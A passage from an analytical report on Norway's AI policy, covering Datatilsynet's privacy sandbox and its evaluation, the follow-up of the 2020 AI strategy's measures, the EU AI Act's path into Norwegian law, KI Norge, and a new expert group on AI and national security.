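| September 2021 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| March 2022 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| February 2023 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The table lists 13 admitted projects, but the evaluators' text gives 12, of which ten had finished and two had just begun. The evaluators probably counted a software company and the public agency it worked with as one project in the text and as two in the table. Health accounted for 19 of the 63 applications and finance for 11.

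Datatilsynet attributed the fall in applications to less publicity and, in 2022, to a narrower description of the projects it wanted. Many early applicants had also misunderstood the scheme and mainly wanted to know whether they had a legal basis. Stenstadvold and colleagues thought fewer applications were not necessarily a problem if the projects were well focused, but warned that having fewer would make it harder for Datatilsynet to include both small start-ups and large agencies.

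Participants were very satisfied. They valued having a critical partner who asked why they had chosen one solution over another, and some doubted they would have dared to go ahead alone. The evaluators thought it unlikely that participants could have gained as much in any other way.

The evaluators' main criticism was that the sandbox had too little technical expertise. Datatilsynet could not match the knowledge of some participants and could not give adequate technical advice to those who had none. This also affects the legal work, because technology sometimes solves a problem that legal interpretation cannot. Federated learning, for example, lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. The evaluators also wanted Datatilsynet to approve final reports faster and make them detailed enough for developers to use.

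It was less clear whether the sandbox's help to individual participants had also benefited many others. The number of newsletter subscribers rose from 115 in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023, but several outside experts thought that Datatilsynet mostly reached people who already followed its work. Datatilsynet staff recognised that unless they shared the results widely, they would in practice be offering free consultancy to a select few.

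The evaluation is weak evidence of what the sandbox achieved, though it documents participants' opinions well. Datatilsynet commissioned it, and the six participants had all received free help from the authority that supervises them. The evaluators spoke to someone from only one organisation that could have taken part but did not, and they made no systematic comparison with rejected applicants. They did not assess cost-effectiveness, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per project. The ministries provided NOK 21.2 million from 2020 to 2022, or about NOK 2.1 million for each of the ten finished projects, including the cost of setting up and publicising the scheme. Whether that was good value depends largely on how many others used the lessons, which Datatilsynet had hardly measured.

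### A permanent scheme with a wider remit

The government made the funding permanent in 2023 and widened the sandbox's remit from AI to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general, but AI remained prominent. Datatilsynet chose four projects for the fifth round in December 2023, and generative AI was an unplanned common theme among them, according to DataGuidance's *Norway*.

In one of the later projects, NTNU gave 15 users Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant based on a language model that can search all the emails and documents its user can open. If a student wrote asking for special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot would gain access to that health information. It could also create new sensitive information, for instance by assessing the feelings of people in a meeting. Paul and Åm report that NTNU decided not to deploy Copilot fully. A project like this can be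 worthwhile without producing a new system, so the number of launched products is a poor measure of the sandbox.

By the end of 2024, Datatilsynet had run 16 sandbox projects. In its annual report for 2025, Datatilsynet says it changed the sandbox considerably that year, including how it admits projects, how it works and how long its reports are, partly in response to Agenda Kaupang's evaluation. It finished two projects that year, one on letting others act on a hospital patient's behalf and one on safer use of biometric data, and had eight under way at the end of the year.

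Five of the eight were joint projects with Finanstilsynet on sharing data to fight economic crime. The two regulators admitted all five applicants (Finanstilsynet, *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling*, 2025). Banks must look for money laundering and protect their customers' data, so advice from only one regulator could leave them in breach of the other's rules. One project recommended that banks start sharing data manually as soon as possible, then set up a central hub (Norsk Regnesentral, *Sandkassearbeidet med Finanstilsynet og Datatilsynet*, 2026). The hub still needed legal clarification, and the project planned to follow up proposed changes to the law on financial institutions.

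According to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026), Datatilsynet was to spend NOK 6 million on its sandbox in 2026. This was about a third less than the ministries had provided in 2022. Datatilsynet was to spend another NOK 3.9 million on a separate sandbox under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

### The AI Act's sandbox

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox. Schultz's slides for Digdir, *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, gave August 2026 as the final deadline, but the EU has since moved it to 2 August 2027. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026. In Norway the sandbox also depends on the AI bill, which would bring the AI Act into national law.

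Any provider covered by the AI Act can apply, so this sandbox comes close to the single sandbox for all AI that the ministry thought made little sense in 2020. But there is now one law covering AI to give guidance on, and other authorities are to join when a project falls within their fields.

The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance decided that Digdir, the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) and Datatilsynet would run the Norwegian version together. According to the ministry's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), the sandbox will belong to KI Norge, Digdir's unit for responsible use of AI. Digdir led the planning. Nkom will coordinate supervision under the AI Act, and Datatilsynet will supervise any processing of personal data. Datatilsynet also continues to run its own sandbox alone. In early 2026 the three agencies were still setting up the joint sandbox.

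Datatilsynet says only that it does not intend to take corrective action during a project, whereas the AI Act bars authorities from fining participants who follow the agreed plan and act in good faith. Critics cited by Paul and Åm fear that this protection could amount to an exemption in practice if companies test high-risk systems on real people. Neither sandbox approves products, but a final report under the AI Act carries more weight because the bodies that check whether a system meets the Act's requirements should take it into account and speed up their assessment where reasonable. The report does not create a presumption that the system complies.

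The new sandbox may also help with the problem that stopped NAV. Schultz lists among the reasons to take part the use of personal data to develop and test certain systems, including those for better or more efficient public services, so a model like NAV's might qualify. NAV would still need a legal basis for handling each person's case when it put the model into use, but existing law could already cover that in 2022.

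## What the digitalisation ministry kept and changed

Astrup signed the 2020 strategy as minister of digitalisation in the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation. Later that month he became head of the whole ministry, and Linda Hofstad Helleland took over digitalisation. Jonas Gahr Støre's government, which came to power in October 2021, kept digitalisation in the local government ministry for two years. In October 2023 Støre appointed Karianne Tung minister of digitalisation. Her new Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (the digitalisation ministry), which is preparing the AI bill, opened on 1 January 2024.

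Torgeir Micaelsen succeeded Tung in September 2026. That month, the commentator Haraldsen (2026) wrote in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* that Micaelsen's first task must be an entirely new AI strategy. Three weeks later, the government announced a new strategy for the first half of 2027, according to Jørgenrud (2026) in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*.

Until that strategy appears, the 2020 one has no formal successor. The ministry gave it no end date, though some accounts describe it as expired. Newer policies have taken over its subjects one by one.

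### What "followed up" means

In September 2024 the government reported to the Storting on all 51 measures. In the status list published by Stortinget, it marked 31 as followed up, 18 as under way, one as stopped (the health analysis platform) and one as not begun. The results differ a good deal between the strategy's chapters:

| Chapter of the 2020 strategy | Measures | Followed up | Under way | Stopped or not begun |
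|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, language, regulation and infrastructure | 24 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Research, education and skills | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Innovation in business and the public sector | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsible AI and security | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The government had followed up two-thirds of the measures in the first three chapters, but only three, or a third, of those on responsible AI and security, and its follow-up on those three was thin. The first was a promise that AI in Norway would rest on ethical principles. As evidence, the government cited the seven principles in the 2020 strategy itself, Digdir's guidance and its work on the AI Act. The second was a promise to continue taking part in European and international forums. The third was a forum where the consumer, competition and data protection authorities would cooperate. The only evidence for it is a white paper from the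 2018–2019 parliamentary session, before the strategy came out, and the Storting's response to that paper.

"Followed up" means that the government did something related to the measure, even if it did not last or work. For example, the list includes Startoff, a programme that brought start-ups and public agencies together from January 2021 until it closed in 2023. Five of the 31 measures were promises to present a white paper, which the government did. One follow-up was almost the reverse of the promise. The ministry had undertaken to look for rules that hindered useful AI, but the follow-up listed is a working group that considered whether Norway needed more regulation than the AI Act provides.

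The one measure nobody had begun was a set of guidelines on who owns the results when public bodies and companies develop AI together. The government's reason was that the public sector was at an early stage of developing and using AI. That is an odd reason to wait, since agencies need such guidelines before they sign contracts.

Transparency in public systems is the most important unfinished measure for people whose cases an agency decides. The ministry promised to require it, but more than four years later the government was still considering changing the Public Administration Act to do so. The government was waiting for EU law on several other measures, and expected the AI Act to provide more sandboxes, standards for responsible AI and the powers supervisory authorities needed.

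### A target for using AI

The government published a national digitalisation strategy, *Fremtidens digitale Norge* ("The Digital Norway of the Future"), in the same month as the status list. It covers far more than AI and aims to make Norway the most digitalised country in the world by 2030. The government also wants a national infrastructure for AI by then. Its target is for 80 per cent of public bodies to use AI in 2025 and all of them by 2030. None of the 51 measures from 2020 had a target of this kind.

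The share of state bodies using AI rose from 34 per cent in the autumn of 2023 to 70 per cent in a survey reported in April 2025. The rise is probably real, since assistants based on language models became widely available in the same period. But an agency can count as a user whether it has one chatbot or has rebuilt its case handling, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

Use of AI is a poor measure of its benefit. Haraldsen complained that the digitalisation strategy had almost ordered the public sector to use AI, while nobody could trace the gains. He cited the AI researcher Inga Strümke, who had said that organisations seldom measure their gains from AI and that those that do find gains close to zero. He also described a report by the consultancy Menon, which found that AI could make 155,000 full-time public sector positions superfluous. Three researchers objected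 that the figures came from an AI model.

AI may have produced gains that no one has measured. Lånekassen could measure what its model achieved in 2018 because it had set up a control group beforehand. A target for the share of agencies using AI gives them no reason to do the same. Haraldsen was most worried about the municipalities, which are short of money and mostly lack the resources Oslo has for introducing AI carefully. He cited Tromsø as one example of what can go wrong, since it had used AI to prepare the factual basis for reorganising its nurseries and schools.

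### From principles to duties

The largest change from 2020 is the move to binding law. The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, such as manipulating vulnerable people, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, for example in recruitment, education and health. Its main requirement for systems such as chatbots is that people know they are dealing with AI. Most AI falls into none of these groups, and the Act sets no requirements for it. General-purpose models, including large language models, have separate rules.

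The AI Act is therefore narrower than the seven principles, which in theory apply even to a spelling checker, but it is much stricter where it applies. The Act treats as high-risk systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. It is debatable whether this includes Lånekassen's model, which only selects students to check. If it does, the developer would have to examine the training data for bias that could lead to discrimination, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Lånekassen would also have to assess the effect on students' fundamental rights before using the model.

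The Act also eases the conflict between privacy and equal treatment, which the 2020 strategy left developers to resolve. It lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. NAV had no such rule when it wanted to test its sick-leave model.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider itself still assesses whether the system meets the requirements. The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet) welcomed the Norwegian AI bill as great progress, but in its *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025) it criticised the heavy reliance on self-regulation and self-certification and doubted that supervision would be strong enough. The 2020 strategy had the same weakness, although under the AI Act a supervisor can at least demand the documents and impose penalties.

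### How the Act reaches Norway

EU regulations do not apply automatically in Norway. The EEA countries and the EU must first agree to include the AI Act in the EEA Agreement, with any adaptations it needs. According to Europalov, the Act requires a reservation under Article 103, so Norway is not bound until the Storting consents. Norway must also make the Act part of its own law. On 30 June 2025, the digitalisation ministry sent out for consultation a draft bill that would do this and add what the Act leaves to each country, such as who supervises it.

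DFØ (2024), the government's agency for public management, compared four candidates for the coordinating role: Datatilsynet, Digdir, Nkom and a new body. It advised against a new body and recommended Nkom, but wanted the government to reconsider the choice once it had more experience. The government followed the recommendation in March 2025. According to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), Nkom will make sure authorities interpret the rules the same way and will be Norway's contact point for the EU. Sector authorities will supervise AI in their own fields, as the 2020 strategy expected. Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, will keep that role under the AI Act.

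The ministry's consultation letter asked for views on this division of work and, according to Nkom's reply, on the ministry's assessment that existing arrangements sufficiently secured the supervisors' independence. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) insisted that both the supervisor and the appeals body be independent. It also asked the ministry to appoint the supervisors quickly and to use its national discretion for a general ban on remote biometric identification, especially by companies.

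Nkom's independence matters because it belongs to the same ministry as Digdir, which wants every public body to use AI by 2030. A strict decision against a public system could delay the ministry's target. Nkom need not give in to such pressure, but clear legal protection would make it easier to resist.

Other replies were more favourable. Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet (2025), the directorate that runs NAV, supported most of the proposal and liked that the government could fill in details through regulations as it gained experience. In its *Høringssvar*, the technology industry body TEK Norge backed the aim of combining responsible use with innovation and competitiveness. In *Regjeringen må nå gå fra KI-ambisjon til handling*, an opinion piece for the employers' organisation Virke, Dingsør and Lystad (2026) wrote that many companies were unsure about rules, liability and risk and had trouble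 moving from pilot projects to large-scale use. They wanted faster guidance and public procurement that favoured open standards.

### The position in December 2026

Tung had planned for the law to take effect in late summer 2026, and in March 2025 she said Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". By August 2026, Norway had fallen behind. She told the news agency NTB that she aimed to put a bill before the Storting in spring 2027, but that progress depended partly on negotiations with the EU, as reported in Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026).

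Meanwhile, EU amendments to the Act had taken effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as education, employment and policing until December 2027, according to the Danish employers' organisation Dansk Industri. For AI in products such as machinery, lifts and toys, the deadline is August 2028. On 30 October the digitalisation ministry opened a consultation on adding these changes to the Norwegian bill. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the ministry's consultation paper attributed the EU's delay to technical standards, guidance and national supervision taking longer than expected. Micaelsen argued that the changes would simplify the requirements and give businesses more room to test new products.

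As of early December 2026, Norway has neither an AI act in force nor a bill before the Storting. If the ministry keeps to spring 2027, the law could still arrive before the EU's high-risk rules start to apply, because the EU has postponed them. But Norway is already behind the EU on other rules. The first bans took effect in the EU in February 2025, and since 2 August 2026 companies there have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deep fakes. The fourth principle of the 2020 strategy called for people to know when they are dealing with a machine, but the AI Act's version of that duty does not yet bind companies that operate only in Norway. Norwegian companies whose systems are used in the EU must comply there.

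Tung replied that AI was still regulated during the delay, because data protection, criminal and copyright law applied. That is true, and the 2020 ministry had relied on existing law in much the same way. But general laws do not always include the specific duties or permissions needed for AI, which was the problem NAV faced.

The government is also prepared to act without waiting for the EU. In October 2026 it announced a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places and an expert group to advise on permanent national rules (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller*, 2026). In 2020 the ministry had warned against regulating a technology too early. The ban is partly consistent with that warning, since people could still use the glasses elsewhere.

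### KI Norge and the workplace agreement

Alongside the law, the ministry has built up an advisory service, KI Norge, which Tung announced in March 2025 and launched in June 2026 under Hans Christian Holte, a former head of NAV. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, she wanted it to help organisations that do not know whether they may use AI or where to begin, or that cannot afford consultants. The service continues guidance work that Digdir had started.

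In its budget proposal for 2027, the government gave KI Norge the additional jobs of evaluating AI models, including their safety, and being Norway's contact point for AI safety institutes abroad. *Regjeringen tar til orde for «ansvarlege» KI-kutt i staten* (Rognsvåg, 2026) reports that the proposal includes an extra NOK 30 million for this work.

Lasse Ruud, who runs the AI company PowerAI, put KI Norge's proposed funding for 2027 at NOK 45.1 million and asked what it was supposed to achieve. In *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* (Ruud, 2026), he imagined a municipality choosing between two models for answering residents' questions. One writes clear answers but sometimes misses an exception in the municipality's own rules, while the other is more cautious and passes more questions to staff. Whoever is responsible for the telephone queue may prefer the first, and whoever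 has to correct wrong answers may prefer the second. Ruud concluded that KI Norge should at least show how it reaches its advice, because otherwise the judgement of a few people could become a national recommendation.

His example also suggests that a small Norwegian unit could usefully test how models handle Norwegian municipal rules. Foreign institutes can examine whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but they are unlikely to check this. Michael Riegler, a researcher at Simula, similarly advised the government in October that Norway should take a lead in independent testing adapted to the context of use. Ruud pointed out that if twenty municipalities were considering similar systems, one thorough test could save the other nineteen work and bad purchases. The ministry might not welcome the result, however. Ruud asked whether the minister would count it as a success if ten municipalities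 decided not to buy a system on Holte's advice. The question is fair because the unit must both spread AI and assess its risks.

The government has kept to voluntary cooperation on AI in working life. On 2 October 2026 it signed an agreement on AI, running until the end of 2029, with eight employer and employee organisations. The parties committed to involving employees when introducing AI, improving skills, preventing exclusion from work and sharing the benefits, according to Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026). The digitalisation ministry leads the follow-up. Bevanger's *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life* (2026) calls Norway the first country with a joint national agreement of this kind.

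It is a declaration of intent that leaves open what happens when AI makes jobs unnecessary. In the previous year's budget, the government had wanted the gains from digitalisation and AI to mean fewer employees or less need for new ones. Rognsvåg found the proposal for 2027 milder in tone, with its stress on responsible use and cooperation with employee representatives. But the government still expected agencies to maintain their services without more staff by automating routine work. The day before it presented the proposal, news broke that the bank DNB would cut 400 positions because of AI agents that write code.

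### Safety and national security

The 2020 strategy left out defence and treated general AI, meaning systems able to perform the full range of human intellectual tasks, as a distant prospect. Under its two security measures, the National Security Authority was to use AI against digital attacks and learn to protect AI systems. Both measures were still under way in 2024.

By autumn 2026 the government had begun to treat advanced AI as a possible danger in itself. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued an international appeal after company heads, developers and researchers had warned that the technology could become hard to control. The head of Microsoft Norway, Kristine Dahl Steide, summarised the appeal's demands as testing before launch, independent evaluation and common safety standards, and said Microsoft supported them. According to Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*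 (2026), the government then began preparing a strategy covering both AI and AI safety. The AI researcher Morten Goodwin welcomed the Norwegian initiative for international control.

The digitalisation ministry also appointed an expert group on 13 November to assess what AI means for fundamental national security interests. Olav Lysne, a professor at Oslo Metropolitan University who has led earlier government inquiries into digital vulnerability, heads the group. It has eight members, according to *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (Teige, 2026). *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that its subjects range from biological weapons to AI that escapes human control. Few of the 51 measures would help much against either, since most were meant to increase the use of AI.

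The group must deliver its advice by 1 March 2027, and the government will use it in the new AI strategy and in a revised national security strategy. The ministry also asked the public to suggest, by 20 November, how ambitious Norway should be, what it needs and which measures should come first (Rognsvåg, 2026, *Ber om dine innspill til norsk KI-politikk*). Micaelsen wants the new strategy to apply across all sectors and to society as a whole. If he keeps to his timetable, he will have at most four months to turn the security group's advice into policy.
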